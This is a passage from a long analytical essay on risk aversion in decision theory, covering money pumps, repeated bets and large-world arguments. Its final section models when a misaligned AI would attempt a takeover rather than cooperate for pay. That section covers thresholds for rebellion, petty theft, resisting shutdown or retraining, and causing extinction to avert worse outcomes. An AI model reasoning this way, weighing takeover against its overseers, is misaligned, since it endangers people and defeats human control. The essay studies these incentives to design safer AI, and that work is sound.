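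That number of animals is Tarsney and Thomas's low estimate of the mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The estimate assumes that 100 billion mammals are alive at any time and that one in ten dies each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Some readers thought a mouse should count for less than a human. Weighting by cortical neurons and lifespan still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ human lives, a thousand times the present population.

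There have been enough past animals to make the view nearly linear in choices about the next few generations, but not in the example gamble, because a civilization that used all the reachable resources might support 10⁵² lives. Making the view nearly linear in that gamble requires other inhabited places. The universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of that life is beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this step, since nobody has found life elsewhere. They think it natural to expect exact agreement with the additive views if the universe is infinite, although defining the average of an infinite population is itself a problem.

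### Curves that don't straighten out

Hubinger's argument needs more than a smooth, rising curve. Take U = 1 − e^(−αx), the bounded function from the first section. With a background B, an addition of x is worth

e^(−αB) × (1 − e^(−αx))

The factor e^(−αB) multiplies every option equally, so it cancels. With α = 10, the agent requires a 9.5% chance in the example gamble whether it is alone or has a trillion neighbouring civilizations. A stretch of a curve looks straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. For this curve, that distance is the same everywhere. For the square root and the logarithm, it grows with the total, so a stretch of fixed length looks straighter as the total increases.

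Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, agrees with Hubinger about bounded views. It argues that if the bound is on the value of the whole universe, humanity's possible contribution is so small that value is linear in practice. This is right if the curve levels off on the scale of the universe, but not if someone sets the curve by asking how much one civilization should care about doubling in size and then applies it to the whole universe.

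Such a person has a different problem, because any gain now adds almost nothing to their utility. With α = 10 and a background of 100, even winning everything is worth less than 10⁻⁴³⁰. If the agent cares about nothing else, its choices between gambles stay the same. But if it also cares slightly about its own comfort or about keeping promises, those concerns will decide what it does. The square-root agent has a milder version of the same problem, because its utility line is straight but nearly flat. If utility stops rising at some ceiling, the agent becomes indifferent between all options once the background reaches that ceiling, which is why Hubinger assumes that utility never stops rising.

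We could rescale the agent's concerns so that each has the same range between its worst and best possible outcomes. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the Forethought series, objects to doing this with moral theories. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who rescaled this way would then have given unbounded theories less than a billionth of their former weight in the same ordinary choices, which seems absurd.

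Flatness matters most when the agent doesn't know how large the world is. Suppose the square-root agent is 99% sure that the rest of the world contains a million times as much value as it could create, and thinks there is a 1% chance that nothing else exists. Winning everything adds only 0.0005 to U in the large world, but 1 in the empty world. The empty world therefore accounts for 95% of the expected utility at stake, and the agent requires a 9.6% chance of winning before it accepts the gamble, nearly as high as if it knew it was alone. Its threshold falls to about 1.02% only if the chance of an empty world is one in a million.

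If the world's size is a fixed fact, averaging over branches cannot remove uncertainty about it. I think this is the most serious difficulty for Hubinger's conclusion.

Hubinger regards the many-worlds interpretation as settled science. If he is right, we can rule out a small world, but Kent, Albert and many others reject the interpretation.

### Agents that decide alike

Hubinger thinks the argument's most likely point of failure is that the agent isn't choosing alone. If similar agents elsewhere reason the same way, it is in a sense choosing for them too, and much more of the total is at stake. But he argues that the multiverse is too large, and the correlation between very different versions of Earth too weak, for this to change the conclusion.

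The numbers support this reply, at least for the square-root agent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of what the similar agents could win together to what exists regardless. It is 1.2% if the two are equal, and still only 4.6% if the similar agents' winnings would make up 99% of all value. The agents must also all bet on the same fact. If each bets on a different digit of π, some win and some lose, and the total is close to its average, as it is with quantum devices.

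Correlation between agents' decisions matters more when a view makes an agent's utility nearly flat over the outcomes it can affect. The inhabitants of a planet might neglect its future because they can hardly change the average across a vast universe. If the inhabitants of planets everywhere reason this way, they could together make the universe 10% worse.

### Counting each universe separately

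An agent can escape the argument by caring about the number of happy people *per universe*, which keeps the background out of the calculation. Hubinger finds this as strange as caring about happy people per acre. Dai, however, would be much less sad if one of two identical Earths in the galaxy disintegrated than if a quantum coin decided whether to disintegrate the only Earth, although half the total is lost in both cases. Dai doesn't claim that this intuition is correct, only that we shouldn't assume it is wrong.

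Forethought considers a version in which the bound applies to the difference humanity makes, and objects that it violates stochastic dominance. Suppose a distant region has no flourishing planets if a fair coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails. One plan adds 40 planets on heads and none on tails. Another adds 11 either way. An agent that counts at most 15 of its own additions chooses the second plan, because it values the first at 7.5 and the second at 11. But the first plan leaves the universe with 20 or 40 flourishing planets, while the second leaves it with 11 or 31, so the first is at least as likely to reach any given total.

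An agent might instead count only what lies in its causal future. Tarsney and Thomas show that two agents who do this can defeat each other even if they have the same values and know all the facts. Suppose Ann and Bob each want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. First, Ann creates either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one at −1, who will still be alive when he does. Then Bob creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

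- If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores them and creates the one person at 6. Ann's average is 3.
- If Ann creates the person at −1, Bob creates three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. Ann's average is 3.5, so this is what she does.

Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives Ann an average of 3.75 and Bob an average of 5.

These are real drawbacks, but someone who feels strongly that our own corner of the universe should contain some survivors may accept them. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* gives a more modest reason to care locally. Nobody outside our region can help the people who already exist in it, so in a big world they have a much stronger claim on our help than people who haven't been born there yet. This limits how much we should value creating new lives, but it doesn't settle how we should gamble with existing ones.

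### Variety and description length

Hubinger's argument treats happy people as interchangeable, though Hubinger thinks the diversity of their experiences also matters. Hubinger thinks this favours large gains in one universe, if anything, because it is easier to make people different from one another when they are all in the same place. Dai replies that an agent might care about diversity within its own branch, in which case each new life adds less as people settle more stars, because it is more likely to resemble an earlier one. This is again a per-universe view, and Hubinger rejects it for the same reason.

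If variety counts across the whole multiverse, a large background can lead an agent that values variety to make only one thing. Imagine an agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips in the multiverse plus the logarithm of the number of staples. If it is the only source of both, it splits its resources evenly. If the multiverse already contains huge numbers of each, it makes only the rarer one, and its utility is almost linear in the number it makes.

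Another way to bring back diminishing returns is to weight experiences by how easily they can be described. UDASSA, which combines the "universal distribution" over computer programs with an "absolute self-selection assumption", gives an experience more weight if a shorter program can pick it out. Each additional bit halves the weight. A short program can pick out a person alone in a big universe by specifying the universe and how to recognize a person. If the universe contains many people, the program needs extra bits to specify which one, so each person's experience gets less weight.

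A rough model shows what this does to value. Suppose a universe has V possible locations and n people. A program can give a person's location, which contributes a weight of 1/V. Or it can use c bits to describe what a person is and then give the person's number on a list, which contributes 2⁻ᶜ/n. Adding up over all n people gives

n/V + 2⁻ᶜ

The first term grows in proportion to the population, but the second is the same for one person as for a trillion. If the second is much larger, an agent gets nearly all the available value by keeping somebody alive in each universe, and a large multiverse doesn't change that. Hubinger guesses that the effect is small, because picking out a place in space should be about as hard as picking out a branch. Hubinger may be right, but the answer depends on V and c, which are hard to estimate.

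### The example gamble in a large world

How an agent with diminishing returns treats the example gamble depends on where it applies them and on what decides whether it wins.

| Agent | Threshold with a quantum device | Threshold with a fixed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Square root within each branch | 10% | 10% |
| Square root of the total, nothing elsewhere | 1% | 10% |
| Square root of the total, 100 times as much elsewhere | 1% | 1.002% |
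| 1 − e^(−100x) of the total, any amount elsewhere | 1% | 63% |

A plan to win all the reachable resources would probably involve both kinds of uncertainty. It might depend on whether some technology is physically possible, which is a fixed fact, and on the outcome of a battle, which may depend on many small accidents. A coin toss can involve either kind. The result of a short, careful toss is practically settled when the coin leaves the hand, but in a long toss, collisions with air molecules can amplify quantum randomness enough to determine the result.

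A large world can also make a linear agent more cautious about gambling with resources. Forethought points out that a classical utilitarian might use resources for acausal trade with distant civilizations, in which each side, without any contact, keeps its part of a bargain because it predicts that the other will. The agent would trade with the most valuable partners first, so later resources would gain it less. Returns would also diminish if it used resources to look for ways to create infinite value, since it would try the most likely ones first. As in Salamon's exotic physics case, such an agent could want far better odds than 1% before accepting the example gamble.

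### Splitting the timeline on purpose

If logical risks are worse than physical ones, we might try to convert them into physical ones. Some people have proposed making important decisions with quantum random numbers, so that different branches try different policies and don't all fail together. For example, a large donor could decide this way whether to fund an AI company. If each of two branches has a 50% risk of extinction and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 75%, compared with 50% if both share the same fate.

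Suppose a government can speed up AI research or slow it down. One policy is safe and the other leads to catastrophe in 98% of branches, but the government thinks each is equally likely to be the safe one. If it picks one policy for every branch, either all the branches survive or 2% do. If it lets a quantum coin decide, 51% survive whichever policy is safe. An agent with linear utility is indifferent between these options. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total surviving share, assuming nothing of value exists outside these branches, values the single policy at 0.57 and the coin at 0.71. It prefers the coin unless it is more than 67% confident about which policy is safe.

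*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* adds that survivors spread across more kinds of universe could revive more of those that went extinct. This would require travel between universes, another kind of connection that branches don't seem to have.

Splitting doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival within a branch or raise the expected number of survivors. Critics point out that it also makes catastrophe in some branches almost certain. If it is good in itself that humanity survives somewhere, it may be equally bad that humanity dies out somewhere. Someone who would rather save one family member for certain than gamble on saving all of them will probably not consider the two equally important.

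A stronger objection is that the world splits constantly on its own. Quantum noise affects which genes a child inherits and perhaps when a neuron fires, so there are probably already ordinary branches in which people chose the other policy. Supporters reply that some disasters may be hard to avoid by accident. Small changes to history might not have prevented the industrial revolution, and might likewise not prevent a dangerous technology, in which case only a deliberate change of policy would make the branches differ enough.

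Randomizing also loses expected value whenever we have some idea of which policy is better, and with a large background this loss outweighs the benefit of randomizing. If the rest of the world contains 100 times as much value as the branches at stake, the square-root agent should pick a policy instead of randomizing as soon as it is 50.1% confident that the policy is the safe one.

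## Whether a reflective agent would keep its risk aversion

A capable agent can examine its own preferences, and some philosophers think it would then give up most of its risk aversion. One argument is that risk-averse agents accept trades that leave them worse off. Another is that risk aversion makes little sense for an agent that will face thousands of gambles, or that has thousands of copies facing the same gamble. Both arguments are much stronger against agents that weight probabilities unequally than against some agents with curved utility functions.

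### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but with less money, even though it wants to make each trade. Two trades are enough to pump the agent with linear utility and r(p) = p².

Suppose this agent will get everything if a fair coin lands tails and a sure 1% if it lands heads. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace the sure 1% with a 5% chance of everything, for a fee of 0.1% of all resources. The agent values its prospects at 0.276 with the replacement and 0.258 without it, so it pays. If the coin lands heads, the 5% chance is worth only 0.0025 to the agent, and it pays another 0.1% to get the sure 1% back. It has now paid one fee on tails, or two on heads, for exactly the prospects it had at the beginning. (Assume that it has a small reserve to pay from.)

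The trader can't do this to the square-root agent, because its choice on heads doesn't depend on what would have happened on tails. Forethought makes the same point about agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose utility is 1 − e^(−αw). They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on them. If their probabilities are coherent, they also avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. This holds for every agent that maximizes expected utility, however sharply its utility curve bends, at least when gambles have finitely many outcomes.

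A risk-weighting agent can avoid the pump in two ways. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it would pay to swap back, so it declines the first trade, but this leaves it with a plan that it ranks below another one on offer. A *resolute* agent makes the first trade and sticks to its plan. If the coin lands heads, it accepts the 5% chance even though it would by then prefer the sure 1%. It overrides that preference because of a coin toss that is already over.

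### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Stefánsson (2020) notes in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* that the hundred bets together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 0.04% chance of losing money.

In 1963, Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer will refuse a series of 100 bets if it would refuse a single one at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. Whatever the agent has won or lost after 99 bets, it would rather not take the last one, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

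If we add $100 to every outcome and count in hundreds of dollars, the choice is between a sure 1 and a 50% chance of 3. The table shows how much a set of independent bets like this is worth to each of three agents that start with nothing. An agent takes the bets if they are worth more to it than the sure total.

| Number of bets | Sure total | Linear utility, r(p) = p² | Square-root utility | Utility 1 − e^(−x) |
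|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 3.78 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 141.5 | 149.6 | 64.5 |

All three agents refuse a single bet. The square-root agent accepts two or more bets, because it refuses a single one only when it has almost nothing, so Samuelson's condition doesn't hold. The risk-weighting agent accepts three or more.

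The CARA agent in the last column never accepts. If X and Y are independent,

E[e^(−α(X + Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αY)]

The agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is −1/α times the logarithm of this average. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. A hundred independent copies of a bet are therefore worth exactly a hundred times as much as one, so a CARA agent that refuses a single copy also refuses the hundred together.

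This consistency leads to strange choices. The agent in the table would take a sure 65 over a set of bets that has a 99.96% chance of paying more than 100. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, calls such agents extraordinarily risk-averse. One such agent would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10.

### The long-run argument

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses the colleague's bet to argue against Buchak's theory. Nearly every small gamble in an agent's life is one of many. If the agent considers the whole series and resolutely follows the best plan, it will take almost every small bet with a positive expected gain, as a risk-neutral agent would. So resolute choice, which protects a risk-weighting agent from money pumps, also removes most of its caution. Buchak could allow the agent to consider each bet separately, but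 then its choices would depend on how it happened to frame the bets, and the risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

Zhao extends the argument to moral choices. Suppose rescuers can save four avalanche victims for certain or take a 50% chance of saving ten. Many of us would save the four. But if rescuers face a hundred such avalanches, always taking the chance saves about 500 people instead of 400, and has less than a 3% chance of saving fewer. The choices needn't be identical, and different people can make them. Zhao thinks each of us should follow the rule that we would most like everyone to follow.

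Stefánsson replies that an agent can't choose on behalf of its later selves. Suppose the risk-weighting agent faces the hundred bets one at a time and learns each result before the next choice. It will refuse the last bet, since only one is left. Knowing this, it will refuse the one before, and so on back to the first. It ends up with 100, although it values the plan of taking every bet at 141.5. Stefánsson compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders each do what is best for themselves and together ruin the pasture. Zhao considers such an agent irrational, since it could easily follow the better plan. But resolute choice may, oddly, require a young official and an old one to respond differently to the same epidemic, because only the young one has many decisions ahead.

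Looking only one step ahead doesn't always preserve an agent's caution either. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, points out that an agent's later choices usually leave some risk, which affects its present choice. Suppose the risk-weighting agent is already committed to one coin toss for 3 when someone offers it a choice between a second toss and a sure 1. The second toss would give it a total risk-weighted value of 1.875, and the sure 1 would give it 1.75, so it takes a bet that it would have refused on its own. It therefore demands a gain of three times any possible loss, however small the bet, only if it has no other risks pending. Forethought notes that only CARA and risk-neutral agents make choices that never depend on unrelated risks.

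Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's model makes the agent risk-seeking under one natural way of describing the Allais choices as part of a whole life. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends the theory against this criticism and against Dutch book arguments.

### Where the long run is too short

The long-run argument works because the total gain from n favourable bets grows in proportion to n, while its typical spread grows only as √n. An agent with r(p) = p² deducts about 0.56σ√n for risk, where σ is the standard deviation of one bet.

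When the advantage is small and the spread is large, n, the number of repetitions, must be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. The square-root agent prefers the gamble only if it makes the choice more than 2,540 times, and an agent with utility log(1 + x) needs about 5,060 repetitions. For the agent with r(p) = p², the formula gives about 320,000. Wilkinson gives 11, but 11 gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone.

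A single huge gamble can also outweigh everything else in the series. Suppose the risk-weighting agent expects ten thousand later coin tosses, each for a millionth of all reachable resources. The spread of their total is 0.005% of those resources, which is far too little to affect the example gamble, so the agent still requires a 10% chance of winning. Zhao excludes such cases from the argument. Wilkinson takes them as a reason to keep theories of risk aversion, because we most need a theory to be right about the decisions with the highest stakes.

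Satiable agents are another exception. If an agent wants 100 units and no more, a hundred sure payments of 1 guarantee that it gets them. The bets would give it only a 99.96% chance of having enough, and it has no use for the 50 extra units they would bring on average.

### When the bets aren't independent

All of these results assume that the bets are independent. If a single toss decides all hundred bets, together they pay either 300 or nothing. The risk-weighting agent values them at 75 and refuses them, and the CARA agent in the table values them at 0.7 instead of 64.5.

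Even partial dependence between bets can defeat the long-run argument. Suppose each bet wins 90% of the time if some theory is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and the agent thinks the theory is as likely to be true as false. Each bet still has a 50% chance of winning. But repetition averages out the luck in each bet and leaves the uncertainty about the theory, so the risk-weighting agent values even a very large set at no more than 0.9 per bet and refuses the bets however many there are.

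Dependence between bets can also lead a cautious agent to accept bets it would otherwise refuse. A bet on heads and a bet on tails of the same coin together pay 3 for certain, so a CARA agent that refuses either bet alone will take both over a sure 2.

### Many copies

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replaces one agent's repeated gambles with gambles taken by many similar agents. The argument assumes evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an option using the probabilities it would have after learning that it had chosen that option. If the universe contains a vast number of similar agents facing similar choices, then taking a bet is evidence that many of them take it too. An agent that cares equally about good results everywhere is in effect choosing for all of them, even if it faces only one gamble in its life. The conclusion still holds if a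 minority of agents tend to do the opposite. The argument doesn't apply to someone who follows causal decision theory, and so considers only what a choice brings about.

With finitely many copies, the argument has the same exceptions as before, including CARA agents. Wilkinson thinks it has no exceptions with infinitely many copies. He compares two infinite worlds by adding up the difference in value within a region and letting the region grow. With probability 1, the world in which the copies choose the option with the higher expected value has more value in every large enough region, so even an extremely cautious agent would prefer it as the better world.

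By this reasoning, a CARA agent would refuse a bet on behalf of a trillion copies but accept it on behalf of infinitely many. Such an agent might reasonably doubt the method of comparing infinite worlds rather than its own caution. Zhao observes that a probability of 1 isn't certainty, since a coin could in principle land tails forever. The argument also applies only to agents that add up value across the universe, so it gives an agent that cares about its own resources no reason to change.

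The copies' results may also depend on one another. Wilkinson replies that the averaging still works if the correlation between results fades to zero with distance. That seems plausible for accidents, but mathematics and the laws of physics don't change with distance. If success depends on whether some technology is possible at all, the copies succeed or fail together, so even infinitely many copies don't remove the risk. The argument therefore supports neutrality about physical risks much better than neutrality about logical ones.

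### Self-modification and training

An agent could abandon a preference even if that preference is coherent. Forethought argues that CARA preferences would survive reflection because they have none of the usual defects, so it is hard to see why an agent would abandon them.

An agent that maximizes expected utility judges any change to itself by its present utility function. If the square-root agent became linear, it would accept the example gamble at a 5% chance of winning. It now considers that a mistake, so it has a reason not to change. The risk-weighting agent does have a reason to change, because it knows that its later self won't always follow the plan it now prefers. If it could rewrite itself, it would become an agent that sticks to its plans, and its plan for a long series of small independent bets would be almost risk-neutral.

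But people also change their values because they find an argument about what matters convincing, even when nobody could have exploited their old values, and a reflective AI might do the same. Training can also change an agent's preferences whether or not the agent would approve. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, Yass speculates that training might produce risk-loving AIs if developers increased the reward for late, hard-won improvements to make up for diminishing returns. A commenter on the post doubts this, because the system might learn to delay its solutions instead.

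### Competition and trade

Competition can also favour some attitudes to risk over others. Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins 51% of the time. It stakes $2 each round, whether it owns $1,000 or $1 billion. A Kelly bettor stakes 2% of its wealth, so it bets more as it gets richer. The CARA agent's share of a growing economy will shrink towards zero, though its own preferences give it no reason to regret this. Forethought counts the slower growth as a safety advantage, since an AI that avoids risky investments will find it hard to get rich enough to take over gradually.

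Risk-loving agents have the opposite problem. Yass imagines an AI whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. It owns the world except for one small house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI attacks despite a 1 in 80 billion chance of success, and the bomb destroys everything. One reader concluded that such agents almost always ruin themselves, so we are very unlikely to meet a powerful one.

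The few agents that win can still hold a large share of the resources. If 1,024 agents with one unit each stake everything on ten fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, on average one survives, with 1,024 units. That is as much as 1,024 cautious agents who kept their single units own combined. Opportunities to gamble may also run out. Another reader pointed out that an agent usually needs someone to bet against, so one that has already won everything can stop.

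Agents with different utility curves can both gain by trading risk. In another of Yass's stories, two friends will each have 10 gold pieces in bad times and 40 in good times, with equal probability. Amicus is risk-averse and Vespasian loves risk. Suppose Amicus values the square root of his gold and Vespasian values the square of his. If Vespasian gives Amicus 10 pieces in bad times and gets 10 back in good times, Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.97 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,250. Vespasian now has nothing in bad times and five eighths of the gold in good times, so the risk-lover has more influence when there is more to control.

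A reader suggested a similar deal for the owner of the house. The owner could offer the AI a lottery with slightly better odds than its attack, provided it shuts down and gives back the world if it loses. The AI should prefer this to attacking. But once the lottery is over, the loser has nothing to gain by keeping its word, so the deal needs either enforcement or agents that can predict whether the other side will honour it.

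## How each attitude changes the appeal of an AI takeover attempt

An AI that considers taking over the world faces a version of the example gamble. If it succeeds, it controls everything. If it fails, its developers will probably shut it down or retrain it. If it keeps working for them instead, by default it gets no resources for its own goals. An AI in that position has nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of success is attractive, whether its utility is linear, square-root or bounded.

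The shape of the utility curve starts to matter once the AI has something to lose. In June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill set out Forethought's proposal that developers pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money more or less as they like. Developers would also train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that the AIs prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to win everything.

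### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI has CARA utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). Its developers promise it x dollars for cooperating, and it thinks they will pay with probability P_pay. It thinks a takeover would succeed with probability P_success. If the takeover fails or the developers break their promise, it gets nothing. Winning everything would bring the AI practically to its ceiling of 1, so attempting a takeover is worth P_success to it. It prefers to cooperate when

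P_pay × (1 − e^(−αx)) > P_success

which rearranges to

e^(−αx) < (P_pay − P_success) / P_pay

and, after taking logarithms, to

x > (1/α) × ln(P_pay / (P_pay − P_success))

In Forethought's main example, the AI puts the chance of a successful takeover at 50% and the chance that its developers will keep their word at only 51%. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the formula gives 100 × ln(51), or about $394. The table compares this AI with others that also have a 50% chance of winning everything.

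| Utility | Offer needed if payment is certain | Offer needed if payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| Square root | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | $693,000 | $3.94 million |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $69 | $394 |

An ordinary sum can satisfy the CARA agents because their utility has a ceiling so low that the sum brings them close to it. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough, since the square-root agent also has them but wants nearly as much as the linear agent when it doubts that it will be paid.

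A wage can replace the lump sum. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 now is worth about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, that wage is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for that much output from their best models in 2026. The AI with the smaller α would cost about $1,000 a day, which may still be much less than its work is worth. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how much an AI trusts them or how averse it is to risk. It also recommends paying every running copy, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others.

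The payment the AI requires rises very slowly as its chance of a successful takeover approaches its chance of being paid. Each time the gap between them shrinks by a factor of ten, the AI with α = 0.01 wants about $230 more. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of success and a 50.0001% chance of being paid, $1,312 is still enough. But no sum is enough if the chances are equal, so the credibility of the promise matters much more than the amount promised. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill accordingly argues for institutions that would let people make credible contracts with AIs.

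Developers can also pay an AI for particular pieces of work. Suppose that settling a mathematical conjecture would help with safety, lowering the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A linear AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, and the AI with α = 0.01 would require $1.99. If the work would remove the second AI's chance of a takeover entirely, its price would be $394 if developers could judge the result immediately and $633 if they could judge it only after five years.

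An AI can be cautious with its own money and still take sensible risks for its employer. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader, whose bonuses encourage bolder trades than the trader would make with personal savings. Suppose developers want the AI to be risk-neutral about a project's profit, and let y be the profit as a share of the maximum. They can pay it −100 × ln(1 − 0.9y) dollars, which is about $60 for half the maximum profit and $230 for all of it. With α = 0.01, its utility from the payment is 0.9y, so it maximizes expected profit.

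### Why constant absolute risk aversion

A deal can remain more attractive than a takeover attempt, however large the prize, only if the AI's utility has an upper bound. Forethought prefers constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other bounded utility functions mainly because an AI with CARA utility makes the same choices however rich it is. Wealth that the AI keeps whatever happens cancels out when it compares its options, as does value elsewhere in a large world.

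This independence from wealth also makes CARA easy to reward accurately in training. Given a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 always takes the $40. A square-root agent takes the $40 if it has no money, but gambles if it already has $1,000. To reward square-root behaviour correctly, trainers would therefore need to know how much the AI thinks it has, how much it expects to receive later, and whether it counts other copies' money as its own. For CARA, they need to know only the gamble, provided the AI's other risks are independent of it.

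If the AI would lose its savings in a failed takeover, getting richer makes it more cautious. With $800 in savings, the AI in the example has a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 99.97%.

### When the AI expects to win

No payment will dissuade an AI that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful AIs, but hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, including the same AI earlier in training, and to use their work to align later systems. An AI in training may have good reason to doubt its chances of taking over, because the training run could fail or an apparent opportunity could be a test.

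The probabilities in the formula are the AI's own estimates, so overconfidence is dangerous. An AI whose real chance of success is 5% will still rebel if it believes that chance is 95% and its chance of receiving payment is only 90%.

The AI's other values can make a deal easier to reach. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats a takeover's appeal as depending partly on the AI's attitude to what it would have to do along the way, including any firm prohibitions it accepts. If the necessary lying and stealing lower the value of an attempt by 0.1 for the AI in the main example, the price of cooperation falls from $394 to about $153. A deal also becomes possible, at about $214, when the takeover has a 55% chance of success and the AI has only a 51% chance of being paid.

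### Too much caution

A larger α makes takeover even less attractive, but it also makes small crimes more attractive. Forethought supposes that the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI cooperates when α = 0.01 but steals once α is above about 0.072, because $10 then brings its utility more than halfway to the maximum.

Even the AI with α = 0.01 would steal $75 on those terms. Raising its pay wouldn't deter it, because a 51% chance of any sum is worth at most 0.51 to it, and a 99% chance of $75 is worth 0.52. Making the payment more reliable would help, because an AI that is 99% sure of receiving its $394 has no reason to prefer a smaller theft with the same chance of success.

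### Utility without a floor

CARA utility has a ceiling but no floor. With α = 0.01, each further loss of about $69 doubles an outcome's distance from the ceiling. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its utility depends on the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar lets it create one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of that world.

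Such an AI might seem likely to take over to prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips appear, and that only a successful takeover would prevent this. The chances of success and payment are again 50% and 51%.

| | Attempt a takeover | Cooperate for $394 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 red paperclips, no blue ones | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2,000 red paperclips, 394 blue ones | 0% | 10.2% |

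The AI cooperates even though doing so doubles the chance of catastrophe. Having 394 blue paperclips makes the catastrophe about 51 times less bad by the AI's standards, so a 10.2% chance of the milder version counts about as much as a 0.2% chance of the full one. The total is then just under 10%. This result holds however large the catastrophe is, for the same reason that the AI's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices.

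But the AI must be able to spend its pay in the world where the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe made its money useless, cooperating would leave a 20% chance of the full disaster, so the AI would rebel.

The same condition limits which instructions it will follow. If it has a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay in a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It will accept a thousandfold increase only if that chance is at least 99.9%. Where the initial risk is extremely low, some useful instructions could increase it by more than these limits allow. Forethought therefore advises against giving CARA preferences to an AI whose only goal is to maximize welfare. Like Pettigrew's cautious donor, such an AI might try to bring about human extinction to avoid a small risk of something worse.

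### Takeover as a way to reduce uncertainty

Cooperation may be less safe for the AI than it looks. If the AI spends its wages on paperclips, this will slightly change when people meet, and therefore which children are born. Those children may grow up to make many more paperclips or many fewer. A successful takeover would remove this uncertainty, which gives a risk-averse AI a reason to attempt one.

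Forethought shows that this reason can be very weak. Let M be the factor by which the uncertainty multiplies an outcome's average distance from the ceiling. A successful takeover brings the AI practically to the ceiling, so the expected distance is about 0.5M if it rebels and M × (0.49 + 0.51e^(−αx)) if it cooperates. M appears in both, so it cancels and leaves the original condition. Even if a takeover would produce only 1,000 extra paperclips, the AI needs enough money to make 392.95 paperclips in order to cooperate without the uncertainty, and at most 393.18 with it.

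The result assumes that a failed takeover leaves the future just as uncertain as cooperation does. Suppose instead that uncertainty doubles the expected distance from the ceiling if the agent cooperates, but doesn't increase it after a failed takeover. Cooperating then leaves an expected distance of at least 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, against 0.5 for rebelling, so no payment is enough to make cooperating the better choice. With α = 0.01 and normally distributed uncertainty, a standard deviation of about 118 paperclips would cause this doubling. It isn't obvious, though, why a failed takeover would make the future so much more predictable.

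### Rival offers and threats

An outsider who wants the AI's help can't easily outbid its developers. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and the outsider is at most 50% likely to deliver, it will refuse the outsider even if offered the whole universe. Forethought expects AIs to trust their developers more, because developers can build up a record of paying and an outsider's offer might be a test.

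Threats are harder to deal with. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic imagined a foreign power threatening the AI with the loss of its data centres and all its resources unless it helped that power conquer the world. Thornley replied that developers could threaten the AI's resources more credibly, since they can see more of what it does and already control its pay.

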